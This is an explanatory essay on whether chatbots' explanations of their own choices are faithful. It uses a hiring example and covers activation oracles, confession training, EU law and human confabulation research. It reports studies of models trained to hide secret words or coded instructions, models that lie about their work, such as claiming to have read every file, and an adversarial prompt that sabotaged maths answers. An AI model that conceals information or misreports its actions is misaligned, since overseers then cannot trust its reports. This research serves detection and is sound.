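*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a method for getting models to report habits they learned in training. Models sometimes do this without special training, but unreliably. With the adapters, they could also report habits quite unlike the ones used to teach the skill. The paper leaves open whether the models have privileged access to those habits or describe them in some other way.

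### Asking another model to read the activations

A researcher can give a chatbot's activations to a second model and ask about them in plain English, rather than trust the chatbot's own words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer such questions. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the model it examines. The researchers insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and then add a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

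The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples, taking the correct answers from the text that had produced the activations. The oracles had to identify, for example, a chatbot's hidden instructions, whether a review was positive, or which words came just before or after. None of these tasks required explaining why a model had given one answer rather than another.

The most striking tests used models trained to withhold information. In one, other researchers had trained versions of Google's Gemma to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another, a model followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal, and the oracle identified them 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. The oracle missed the secret word in about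 four of five attempts, but it had not been trained on activations from models like these, so the results are good evidence that activations can reveal information a model withholds in its answers.

When an oracle fails, it may confabulate as readily as a chatbot. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle often guessed wrong, and that it answered even when its confidence was low because nobody had trained it to express uncertainty. A subtler problem is text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the original text from the activations and bases its answer on that text. If an oracle rebuilt the two résumés and reported that the chatbot chose A for experience, its answer might be no better than that of an outsider who had read the chat.

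Later work has made the oracles easier to use without solving this. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, cite hallucinations and vagueness as important faults. They changed the training in four ways and describe the gains in capability as marginal. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of attaching a confidence level to an oracle's answer, again using secret words. The best was to list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one, which, like a user's reruns, covers only the causes that somebody has thought of.

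An oracle's failure to report a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activations from whether an oracle can put it into words.

Some newer systems use a different training signal. One model describes the activations in words, another tries to reconstruct them from the description, and both are rewarded for a close match. This encourages descriptions that depend on the activations. But an invented detail may lower the reward only slightly if the rest of the description is good enough to reconstruct the activations, and *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) still treats confabulation as a problem to measure and reduce.

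### Training a model to confess

A developer can also train a model to report what it did, without looking at its activations. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, from December 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 follow its answer with a "confession" stating whether the answer had complied with the model's instructions and policies. Another model judged how honest the confession was, and the confession's reward depended only on that judgement. Admitting to a broken rule therefore didn't lower the answer's reward.

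When the model's answer contained a lie or left out a shortcoming, its confession often disclosed the lie or omission. Training made the confessions modestly more honest. They may be most useful for conduct that leaves a record, as when an agent claims to have read every file.

The judge has no such record for checking an answer to "why did you choose A?" Like the graders in ordinary training, it could reward whatever reason seems believable.

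### What reaches the user

None of these checks comes with a chatbot's reply. The main obstacle is access, because attribution patching and oracles need a model's weights or activations, which the companies behind the most widely used chatbots keep private. Computing time is less of an obstacle, at least for small models. Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model in ten hours on one high-end chip. Plunkett and colleagues needed only to train OpenAI's models further and collect their answers, but they learned about preferences they had trained into the models, not about a choice a user had asked about.

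A developer could use these methods to train its chatbot to explain itself better, and users would benefit without seeing its activations. But users couldn't tell from an explanation like "because A has more experience" whether the chatbot had been trained this way. They would have to take the developer's word that the training had worked, that it covered questions like hiring, and that the latest update hadn't undone it.

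### What European law requires

The law can force a company to explain a decision, and in the EU it has begun to specify what the explanation must contain. The main ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The firm that produced the rating told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which appeared to contradict the refusal.

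The court ruled that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so an algorithm or a list of every computational step is not enough. The court suggested that telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different might be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a rerun with the changed data can test.

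The judgment doesn't mention language models, but the words "actually applied" seem to rule out an account that is merely plausible. The duty also falls on the organisation responsible for the decision, so a company that pasted in a chatbot's self-explanation would presumably still be accountable for its accuracy.

The Court of Justice was less clear about verification. The Austrian court had asked whether the customer must receive enough information to check the explanation herself. Its expert had proposed giving her the formula, her own values and a year of other scores calculated by the same rule. The Court of Justice's answer included no such requirement. But it said that a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show them to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

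The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR's preamble gives recruiting without human intervention as an example. If the employer reads the chatbot's recommendation and then makes their own decision, the right probably doesn't apply.

Article 86 of the AI Act reaches further because it covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk AI system's output, and the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The article gives the person affected, here the rejected applicant, the right to have the employer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't settle whether the model's own explanation would be enough.

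Article 86 of the EU AI Act appears to apply already, but it is doubtful that a job applicant could rely on it before December 2027. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that an amendment published in July 2026 left that date unchanged. *Digital Omnibus AI*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports that the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Article 86 is outside those sections, but they contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and the right depends on that classification.

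The same amendment may do more to reduce reliance on what developers say. The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), puts the EU's AI Office in charge of most systems for which one company makes both the model and the app. The office can order that company to provide access to the system and explain it. It can also fine the company for incorrect information and appoint independent experts to examine the system. But it has these powers to enforce the Act, not to find out for an individual user why a chatbot chose A.

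## How much is an explanation worth if nobody has checked it?

An employer who reads a hiring chatbot's explanation, "I chose A because A has more experience," has to decide how far to believe it before any regulator has inspected the model. Most users will never run the question 40 times to check the explanation, and hardly any can see the model's activations. An unchecked explanation can still be worth something.

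An explanation is evidence about a cause only to the extent that a different cause would have produced a different explanation. Suppose a chatbot tells an employer that it based a choice on experience. The less often it cites experience when something else decided the choice, the more the employer learns from the explanation.

### A worked example, with invented numbers

Suppose either A's experience or the order of the résumés decided the choice. Before asking the chatbot for its reason, the employer thinks there is a 70 percent chance it was experience and a 30 percent chance it was order. The chatbot cites experience 90 percent of the time when experience is the cause, and 75 percent of the time when order is the cause. All the figures in this example are made up.

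In a hypothetical 1,000 such choices, experience decides 700, and the chatbot cites experience after 630 of them. Order decides the other 300, and the chatbot cites experience after 225 of those. The employer therefore reads "experience" 855 times, and it is the real cause in 630 of those cases. Reading that explanation raises the probability that experience was the cause from 70 percent to 74 percent.

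Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (how often the chatbot says it when it is true ÷ how often it says it when it is false)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.90 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged. Fluency and detail matter only if the chatbot writes more fluently, or in more detail, when its explanation is true.

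Suppose the chatbot instead writes, "A came first, and that probably swayed me." It writes this 25 percent of the time when order was the cause and 2 percent of the time when experience was. In 1,000 choices, that makes 75 correct explanations and 14 false ones, so this explanation raises the chance that order was the cause from 30 to 84 percent. It can therefore be strong evidence even though the chatbot leaves it out in three out of four choices that order caused.

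The admission is more informative because it is unusual. People who explain hiring decisions often cite experience and almost never cite the order of the pile, so a chatbot that imitates them is unlikely to mention order unless something prompted it. But the employer would see an admission in only 89 of the 1,000 cases. The lack of one proves little, since order was still the cause in 225 of the other 911, or 25 percent.

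The 2 percent rate of false admissions matters more here than the 25 percent rate of true ones. If false admissions rose to 10 percent, an admission would raise the chance of an order effect only to 52 percent. Hidden-hint tests mostly measure how often models disclose a real influence, so they provide little evidence about how often models make false admissions.

### What a leading question does

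An employer who suspects an order effect may want to ask, "Did you just pick A because A came first?" Suppose the chatbot tends to go along with the suggestion, so this question raises the rate of false admissions from 2 to 20 percent but leaves the rate of true admissions at 25 percent. The 75 true admissions now come with 140 false ones. An admission that would have raised the employer's estimate of the chance of an order effect from 30 to 84 percent now raises it only to 35 percent.

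| What the chatbot says | How often, if order decided | How often, if experience decided | Chance that order decided, after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A has more experience" | 75% | 90% | 26% |
| "A came first", unprompted | 25% | 2% | 84% |
| "A came first", after the employer suggests it | 25% | 20% | 35% |

It may be unfair to keep the rate of true admissions at 25 percent, since a suggestion would probably draw out more of those too. If the chatbot admitted 60 percent of real order effects, an admission would have a 56 percent chance of being true. Even if it admitted all of them, that chance would rise only to 68 percent, because it would still make false admissions.

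The 20 percent is a guess. Huang and Zhang showed that pushback changes many models' moral verdicts, but they didn't count false admissions about causes. There is some evidence from humans in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a classic review of how well people report on their own thinking.

In one experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. The pairs doubled the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as the brand Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that they had probably had an effect, but these reports didn't match the actual effect. Nobody reported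 being influenced on some answers, while on others far more students reported it than the pairs could have influenced, in the most extreme case about 2.4 times as many.

An older experiment by the psychologist Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, shows that people can credit a false cause for an idea and deny the true one. People had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Before setting the cord swinging, Maier had shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, which he knew to be useless as a hint. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and denied that the swinging cord had.

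An employer who wants to ask the chatbot whether order affected its answer can take a precaution based on Maier's decoy. In a separate copy of the chat, the employer can ask the same question about something that almost certainly didn't matter, such as the style of the bullet points. If the chatbot says the style mattered too, its claim about order is very weak evidence.

### People and order effects

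In the review's best-known experiment, 52 people in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer such questions by judging which causes would be plausible, using ideas they share with the people around them. The fabric of a stocking seems a sensible reason to prefer it, but its place on the table doesn't. On this account, people's explanations are right whenever the real cause is obvious, but people don't arrive at them by observing that cause.

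Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five things, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and said how much each factor had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would affect their own judgement of an applicant.

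For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the factors' real effects, and the outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. For how much the readers liked the applicant, the correlation for their reports was −0.31, and for her sympathy and flexibility it was close to zero. The outsiders did no better or worse on these ratings. So the readers' reports were sometimes accurate, but an employer who had asked for them would have learned little that a stranger couldn't have guessed. Mayne and colleagues found a similar result in language models: another model's explanation provided most of the predictive benefit of a model's own.

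Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in this evidence. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. People in the stocking study might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And another factor could have mattered more than the one the researchers changed, in which case people were right to name it.

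The dispute never reached a clear result. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) describe how hard it was, in comparisons with outsiders, to separate introspection from the other things that shape a report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics mistake the causes of a decision for the process of deciding, which is what introspection is properly about. On this view, a shopper might accurately describe how they compared the fabrics without knowing why they chose the last pair. That may defend introspection against the stocking study, but it doesn't help an employer who wants to know what caused a choice.

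### Reasons for a choice nobody made

A later series of experiments avoided some of these problems by using a card trick. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the pictures, handed over the face the person had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

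People noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Including trials where people said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26 percent. In the rest, people explained a choice they hadn't made. Some cited features that only the swapped face had, so these could not have been reasons for the original choice. Others described the face they had picked, for example by praising the woman's smile when the swapped face wasn't smiling. The lead researcher, Petter Johansson, told the BPS Research Digest that later interviews ruled out that people had noticed but were afraid to speak up.

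Three raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap scored them for emotion, detail and confidence. The scores showed no difference between real and swapped choices. In a 2006 paper, Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler signs by comparing 228 explanations of real choices with 163 of swapped ones. They counted kinds of words and used software that maps similarities in meaning, and found very few differences.

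People explained choices they hadn't made in the same words, and with the same confidence, as choices they had made. A listener who had only the words could hardly have told the two kinds of explanation apart. This doesn't prove that people invent their reasons for real choices.

Lindsey similarly prefilled the word "bread" in Claude models' responses, and when asked about it, the models usually answered that it was unintended. But an unrelated word is far easier to notice than an "A" where the model would have written "B", so a swapped hiring recommendation might be much harder to detect.

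### Why ask people for reasons, then?

If people also confabulate, dismissing a chatbot's reasons may seem unfair. People still ask colleagues why they hired someone. Lund University Cognitive Science's *Choice Blindness summary* (2011), from the group behind the card trick, calls people's reports about their choices an "indispensable foundation" of research in the humanities and social sciences.

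Comparing chatbots with people gives more reason to doubt people's explanations than to trust a chatbot's. Nisbett and Wilson warned social scientists that asking people what had influenced them could be quite misleading. An employer who distrusts a manager's account of how the order of options affected a choice has the same grounds for distrusting a chatbot's.

One reply in defense of human explanations is that people commit themselves to the reasons they give and can be held accountable for them. A manager who says "I chose A for experience" has announced a standard. If the manager passes over a more experienced applicant next week, colleagues can ask why, and the manager has a reputation to protect and perhaps a tribunal to face. The stated reason can therefore shape the manager's later choices, even if it wasn't the real reason for the first one.

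This explains well why people ask one another for reasons, but it doesn't make those reasons accurate about the past. Accountability discourages lying and inconsistency, but the people choosing stockings may not have lied or been inconsistent. Accountability could also make explanations less informative. A manager who fears a complaint has a motive to cite experience whatever decided the choice, which would raise the 75 percent in the worked example.

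A chatbot's commitment is even weaker. Its explanation remains in the conversation and may influence later answers there, but a new chat starts without it unless the app has stored it. When GPT-5.2 was given a mirrored version of a driving dilemma, it dropped the principle it had given as its reason in the first version. The chatbot loses nothing by doing this, whereas a person who did it in front of colleagues would be expected to explain the change.

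The people responsible for a chatbot can be held to account. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that self-explanations could help developers, regulators and the people affected to audit and contest automated decisions, though they add that explanations alone are not enough where the stakes are high and no human is involved. An employer could also adopt "more experience wins" as a rule, apply it to every applicant and answer for the results. Experience would then be the employer's own reason for hiring A, though it would still be unclear why the chatbot recommended A.

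### How convincing are explanations of wrong answers?

Weak evidence does little harm if readers give it little weight, but they often give explanations too much. Most research on this measures whether an explanation makes people trust an answer, rather than whether they believe the explanation's account of what caused the answer. The two are related, because a reader wrongly persuaded of the answer has less reason to ask where it came from.

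Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, studied a task fairly close to hiring. GPT-4o used a few facts about a person to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Then 320 people made the same judgements, some with only the prediction and others with GPT-4o's explanation as well. The explanations didn't make people more accurate. People followed the prediction more often when they saw a neutrally worded explanation, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Explanations written to be extremely persuasive were less effective at getting people to follow the prediction, perhaps because readers noticed the attempt to persuade them.

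In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati asked school leavers to judge whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam were right. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew some science but generally not enough to solve the problems themselves.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
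|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was 60.4 percent, the same as for people who saw the arguments for and against. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could be due to chance.

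The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes to 83 percent of the one-sided arguments, the highest share for any type of explanation, and to 56.5 percent of R1's own reasoning traces, the lowest. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards. It was given R1's answers without the reasoning behind them, so the arguments had no connection with R1's thinking.

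Three other studies show how far a model can go in defending a wrong answer when someone tells it to. Because the models were following that instruction, the studies don't show what a chatbot does when a user simply asks for its reasons.

- In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues asked people to rate wrong answers to commonsense questions from 1 to 5. Explanations by GPT-4 raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53. Those by two other models of the time raised it by 0.1 or less. The researchers had deliberately chosen wrong answers that were nearly as good as the right ones.
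- Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, also used commonsense questions and a five-point scale. Supporting arguments by GPT-4o raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.46 and, surprisingly, lowered those of right answers by between 0.26 and 0.44. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is so obvious after all.
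- Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, had 205 people rate their trust in answers on a seven-point scale. When people said they were going by the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones, at 4.53 against 4.59. When they said they were going by their own knowledge, the gap was much wider, at 4.47 against 5.76.

Explanations can also help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People recovered from the AI's mistakes 27.5 percent of the time when they saw only its answer, and 47.5 percent when they also saw a language model's explanation. Their overall accuracy rose from 48.5 to 72.5 percent with the explanation.

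The difference may lie in what readers can check. A careful reader can test the steps of an argument about a logic question against the question itself, but a school leaver can't easily do that with advanced physics. If this is the reason, explanations help most when they justify an answer, and least with the claim that experience *caused* the recommendation, because that claim contains no steps to check.

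### Are these texts explanations at all?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) thinks it is a mistake to call a chatbot's reasons for its own answer "explanations". Sarkar proposes the word "exoplanations" for statements that look like explanations of an AI's output but cannot be grounded in whatever produced it. Sarkar argues that if the model has no access to information about the earlier run when it writes its reasons, it is "theoretically impossible" for them to reflect that run.

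Sarkar illustrates the practical worry behind the new word with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to verify a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that legal databases contained it. The reply was worthless as evidence because ChatGPT could write it about a made-up case as easily as about a real one.

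In the worked example, Sarkar's claim means that a self-explanation's likelihood ratio is always exactly 1, apart from luck. The argument depends on models having no access to their earlier processing, but Lindsey's prefill experiment showed that some Claude models do have such access. Their self-explanations could therefore be informative, although the experiment doesn't show that models draw on their earlier processing when they give reasons.

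A second difficulty is Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations predict its answers slightly better than another model's explanations do. Sarkar accepts the approximation tools LIME and SHAP as true explanations. It would be odd to accept those tools but rule out in principle a text that also carries information about how the model behaves.

A defender of Sarkar's view could fairly answer that LIME's output depends on the model's behaviour by design, while a self-explanation depends on it only slightly, in ways that are hard to predict, and perhaps only through general habits. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) takes a similar but more careful position. It credits models with generating rationales, which can be useful, but not with identifying the source of a decision, because a plausible rationale doesn't show where the decision came from.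 Unlike Sarkar's "cannot", the "yet" in its title leaves room for better evidence.

Sarkar suggests that a chatbot asked for its reasons should first say that it cannot explain its own behaviour, and then give arguments for and against its answer. The arguments would suit an employer who is still choosing between A and B. The disclaimer is too strong, and it would also lose the unprompted admission that A came first, which may be the most informative thing the chatbot could write.

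## When is a guess about the cause still useful?

Sarkar's disclaimer is a warning not to treat a chatbot's reasons as a finding about how it reached its answer, but those reasons can still suggest what to test. An employer who reads "because A has more experience" can treat it as a hypothesis and test it by cutting A's experience in a new chat. If the hypothesis is false, the test will probably show this, and the employer will have lost only the time it took. An employer who accepts the reason without testing it will be misled if it is false.

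A guess about the cause can be worth testing even if it is probably wrong. If there is a 10 percent chance that the order of the résumés matters, the employer would be foolish to believe that it does, but it could still be worth 40 short chats to find out before giving the chatbot another hundred pairs. To be useful in this way, a guess must be specific enough to fail a test, and the test must be easy to run. When there are several guesses, no particular one has to be right, as long as the true cause is likely to be among them.

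### From a list of guesses to a result

The employer should first ask a plain "why?" and write down the reply, because an unprompted admission such as "A came first" is strong evidence in itself. Then the employer can ask for more causes without suggesting any: "List several features of my message that could have affected your choice, including ones that shouldn't matter. For each one, tell me what I could change to test it." A cause given in reply to this request is not an admission, because the chatbot would have put something on the list anyway.

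Suppose it offers these four:

| Possible cause | Change that would test it | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| The user's remark about leaning towards A | Delete the remark | Seconds |
| A came first | Put B's résumé first | Seconds |
| A has more experience | Cut A's experience to match B's | A few careful edits |
| A's résumé is longer | Shorten it without removing any facts | A rewrite |

Each guess now implies that the chatbot will pick A less often after the change. If the guesses seem about equally likely, it makes sense to start with the one that costs least to test. Otherwise, the employer can divide each guess's chance of being right by the cost of testing it and start with the guess that has the highest result.

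For example, one guess might have a 10 percent chance of being right and take 5 minutes to test, while another has a 30 percent chance and takes 60 minutes. Starting with the quick test takes 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 59 minutes on average, because one time in ten it finds the cause and the employer can skip the long test. Starting with the long test takes 60 + 0.7 × 5 = 63.5 minutes on average. This assumes there is only one cause and every test gives a clear answer, which is optimistic for a chatbot.

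All the tests can share one set of runs of the original message, so testing three causes with 20 runs per version takes 80 chats instead of 120. Suppose the chatbot picks A in 16 of the 20 original runs, 15 when B comes first, 14 when A's experience is cut, and 7 when the remark is removed. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.01 for the drop from 16 to 7. A cautious employer running three tests would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, and the result for the remark is still below the new threshold of 0.017. Chance could easily produce the other two drops.

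The employer can now drop order and experience from the list of possible large effects, though 20 runs can miss small ones. The chatbot gave experience as its reason when asked "why?", and that explanation did badly, although another of A's strengths may have been enough by itself. A less flattering guess from the same chatbot did better, so the employer can leave personal preferences out of the messages about the next hundred pairs.

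The test supports only the part of a guess that it checks. If the chatbot had written, "Your remark suggested that you knew something good about A," the drop from 16 to 7 would show that the remark mattered, but not that the chatbot had drawn this inference from it.

### A guess that no test can refute

Suppose the chatbot had answered, "I weighed everything holistically." That guess would fit if A won less often without the remark, because the remark was one of the things weighed, and it would also fit if A won just as often, because the other things outweighed the remark. No result counts against the guess, so it doesn't help the employer choose a test or predict what the chatbot will do with the next pair.

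"No single factor decided it" can be tested, though it sounds similar. If it's true, removing any one factor should leave A comfortably ahead. In the invented results, A was not comfortably ahead once the remark was deleted. So a vague reply may be worth one follow-up question: "What change to my message would have made you pick B?" Mayne and colleagues found that models often name changes that don't work, but the employer can test them.

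### A program that tests its own diagnoses

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, automated this pattern of guessing and testing. Their program improves prompts, here meaning the standing instructions that developers write for a model. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on a few tasks with the current prompt. Record its reasoning, its answers, its scores and any feedback, such as error messages from software that tried to run its code.
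2. Show the record to a language model, which diagnoses in words how the prompt contributed to the successes and failures, and writes a revised prompt.
3. Run the revised prompt on the same tasks, and discard it if the score doesn't improve.
4. If the score does improve, add the prompt to a pool and score it on a larger set of tasks. Then choose a prompt from the pool to revise next.

When the allotted number of runs is used up, the program returns the prompt with the best average score on the larger set.

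One test used questions that need facts from more than one document, so the system had to search twice. The original prompt for the second search was a single line telling the model to write a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. The final prompt told it to look for what the first search had missed and not just rephrase the question. For instance, if the first search had found the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region. With the program's prompts, GPT-4.1 Mini's score on these questions rose from 38 to 69 percent.

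Across six sets of tasks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, from 45.2 to 54.9. A standard form of reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to its scores, reached 48.9. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 runs on each set, while GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100. Reinforcement learning did better on one of the six sets, a set of competition maths problems. GEPA also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 65.2. Most of GEPA's runs were used to score prompts on the larger set, so checking the ideas took more runs than generating them.

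The diagnoses don't have to be true for this to work, because the program keeps or discards each prompt based on its score. Suppose the diagnosing model attributes a failed search to the ambiguous word "region", when the real problem was that the query copied the question. An instruction to name the region could still fix the problem, and the program would then keep the prompt. It would discard a clumsy prompt even if the diagnosis behind it was correct.

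Agrawal and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that their program had developed entirely on Qwen, and its average score rose by 9.0 points. Those prompts came from diagnoses of Qwen's failures, so their success on a different model can't have depended much on whether the diagnoses accurately described what happened inside Qwen. The diagnoses seem to have captured something about the tasks.

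For the same reason, the scores measure how well the prompts work and are not evidence that models diagnose themselves accurately. The diagnosing model also had much more information than a hiring chatbot does, because it could read a record of the reasoning, with scores and often feedback on what had gone wrong. The employer has no score for whom to hire, so reruns can show that a remark changes the chatbot's choice, but not which choice is better.

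### Stopping too soon and missing the cause

A partly correct guess can do harm. Once the employer finds that the remark affects the chatbot's answer, they may be tempted to stop looking for other causes, even though A's name might affect it too.

Agrawal and colleagues measured a similar problem in their program. When it always revised the highest-scoring prompt so far, Qwen's average score on four sets of tasks rose by 6.1 points. In the example they show, the program found one improvement early and then used its remaining runs trying to refine it. Their preferred method keeps every prompt that scores best on at least one task and picks among them at random, favouring those that score best on more tasks. With this method, the average rose by 12.4 points.

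Always revising the best prompt also lowered the score on one set of questions, which tested how well the model followed instructions. The program chose the final prompt for its high scores on other questions, but that prompt scored 30.4 percent on new ones, compared with 36.9 percent for the original. If a suspected cause survives testing, an employer should likewise confirm it with new runs, ideally on a different pair of résumés.

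A worse problem is that the list may leave out the true cause. Models tend to suggest causes that seem reasonable, so they can miss real ones that don't. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the goal and had their program look for harmless-looking additions to the prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition maths. It found trivia, including the facts that honey never spoils and that the Nile is the longest river in the world. Adding these reduced the share of correct answers from 76 to 10 percent across 150 attempts. Most replies ended with the answer placeholder instead of an answer. The researchers suspect that the trivia interacted with a strict formatting rule. Nobody would have expected GPT-5 Mini to mention such trivia if asked for likely causes of its wrong answers.

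The employer can make the list longer by asking for causes in several new chats, but a chatbot that misses a cause once may miss it every time, and a second chatbot may well miss it too. Published research is a better source because it has already identified order, labels, names and the user's stated opinion as things to check, whether or not the chatbot mentions them.

If every guess fails, the employer can search for the cause without one. They can remove half of the details from both résumés, check whether the chatbot still prefers A, and keep dividing whichever half seems to matter. This can find a cause that nobody thought of. However, heavily cut résumés may look odd enough to change the chatbot's behaviour, and a preference that rests on many small details won't show up in any one half.

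### Using the reasons without the cause

Some researchers value a chatbot's self-explanations for a purpose that doesn't require testing what caused its answer. Sarkar argues that users mainly need help deciding whether an answer is right and what to do if it isn't. When a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula, for example, explaining how the formula works is far more useful than explaining how the model produced it. Sarkar denies that a model's stated reasons can explain its output, but suggests they might still prompt a user to think critically about it. Sarkar cites findings that guiding questions improve reading comprehension and that people judge logic better when an AI system frames its explanations as questions. Neither finding shows that a model's stated reasons would have this effect.

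Herrewijnen and colleagues also want people to treat self-explanations as arguments to assess. In their medical example, a model sets out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor decides. They call an explanation "actionable" if it helps people make better-informed decisions and act effectively. But they also require it to be faithful, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

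These two positions are hard to combine because a doctor can judge whether a blood test supports a diagnosis even if the test did not influence the model.

Whether faithfulness matters depends on what the employer does with the explanation. If A's résumé shows ten years of relevant experience, the employer can safely hire A for that experience, whatever caused the chatbot's choice. But telling B that the chatbot preferred A for experience repeats the causal claim, and misleads B if the claim is false. Herrewijnen and colleagues give a warning that is right about cases like B's but too broad for someone who acts on an explanation only by testing it. They also recommend using explanations for debugging, where a developer can do such testing.

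One-sided arguments can still mislead. An employer who reads only the case for A may never look for B's strengths, even if every sentence about A is true. Giving arguments on both sides, as Sarkar suggests, reduces this risk. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose experiments on whether explanations lead to more accurate decisions, and on whether hearing several perspectives stops groups from settling on an answer too early. Their opinion paper reports no such results.

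### What should a chatbot reply when asked why?

A chatbot could decline to guess and say something like "I can't tell why I picked A." That wouldn't mislead anyone about the cause, but it would give the employer nothing to test.

The chatbot could instead give a guess and label it as one: "It's probably because A has more experience, but I can't confirm that." This is more useful if the employer notices the label. But if the chatbot labels every explanation this way, the label won't help anyone tell better guesses from worse ones.

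Or it could propose a test: "A has more experience, which may be why. Your preference for A or the order of the résumés could also have affected my choice. To check, you could ask again in a new chat without your preference, then with B first, several times each." For a decision as serious as hiring, this is the best of the three because the employer can find out whether the guess is wrong. Testing would be tiresome for a question about which film to watch, where a labelled guess is enough.

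In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) ranks a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one. By that ranking, a chatbot should offer a labelled guess only if it is reasonably likely to be right. That makes sense if the user will either believe the guess or ignore it. If the user is going to test it, a wrong guess does less harm, and an unlikely one may be worth having.

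Two examples in the document resemble the employer's question. In one, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI wants the model to give the reported reasons, add others that "might" apply, and say that neither company has confirmed them. It doesn't want the model to state the reason as fact or dismiss everything as speculation. In the other, a user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a code that a computer can calculate exactly but a model is very unlikely to guess correctly. The model should say that it isn't sure and recommend a tool.

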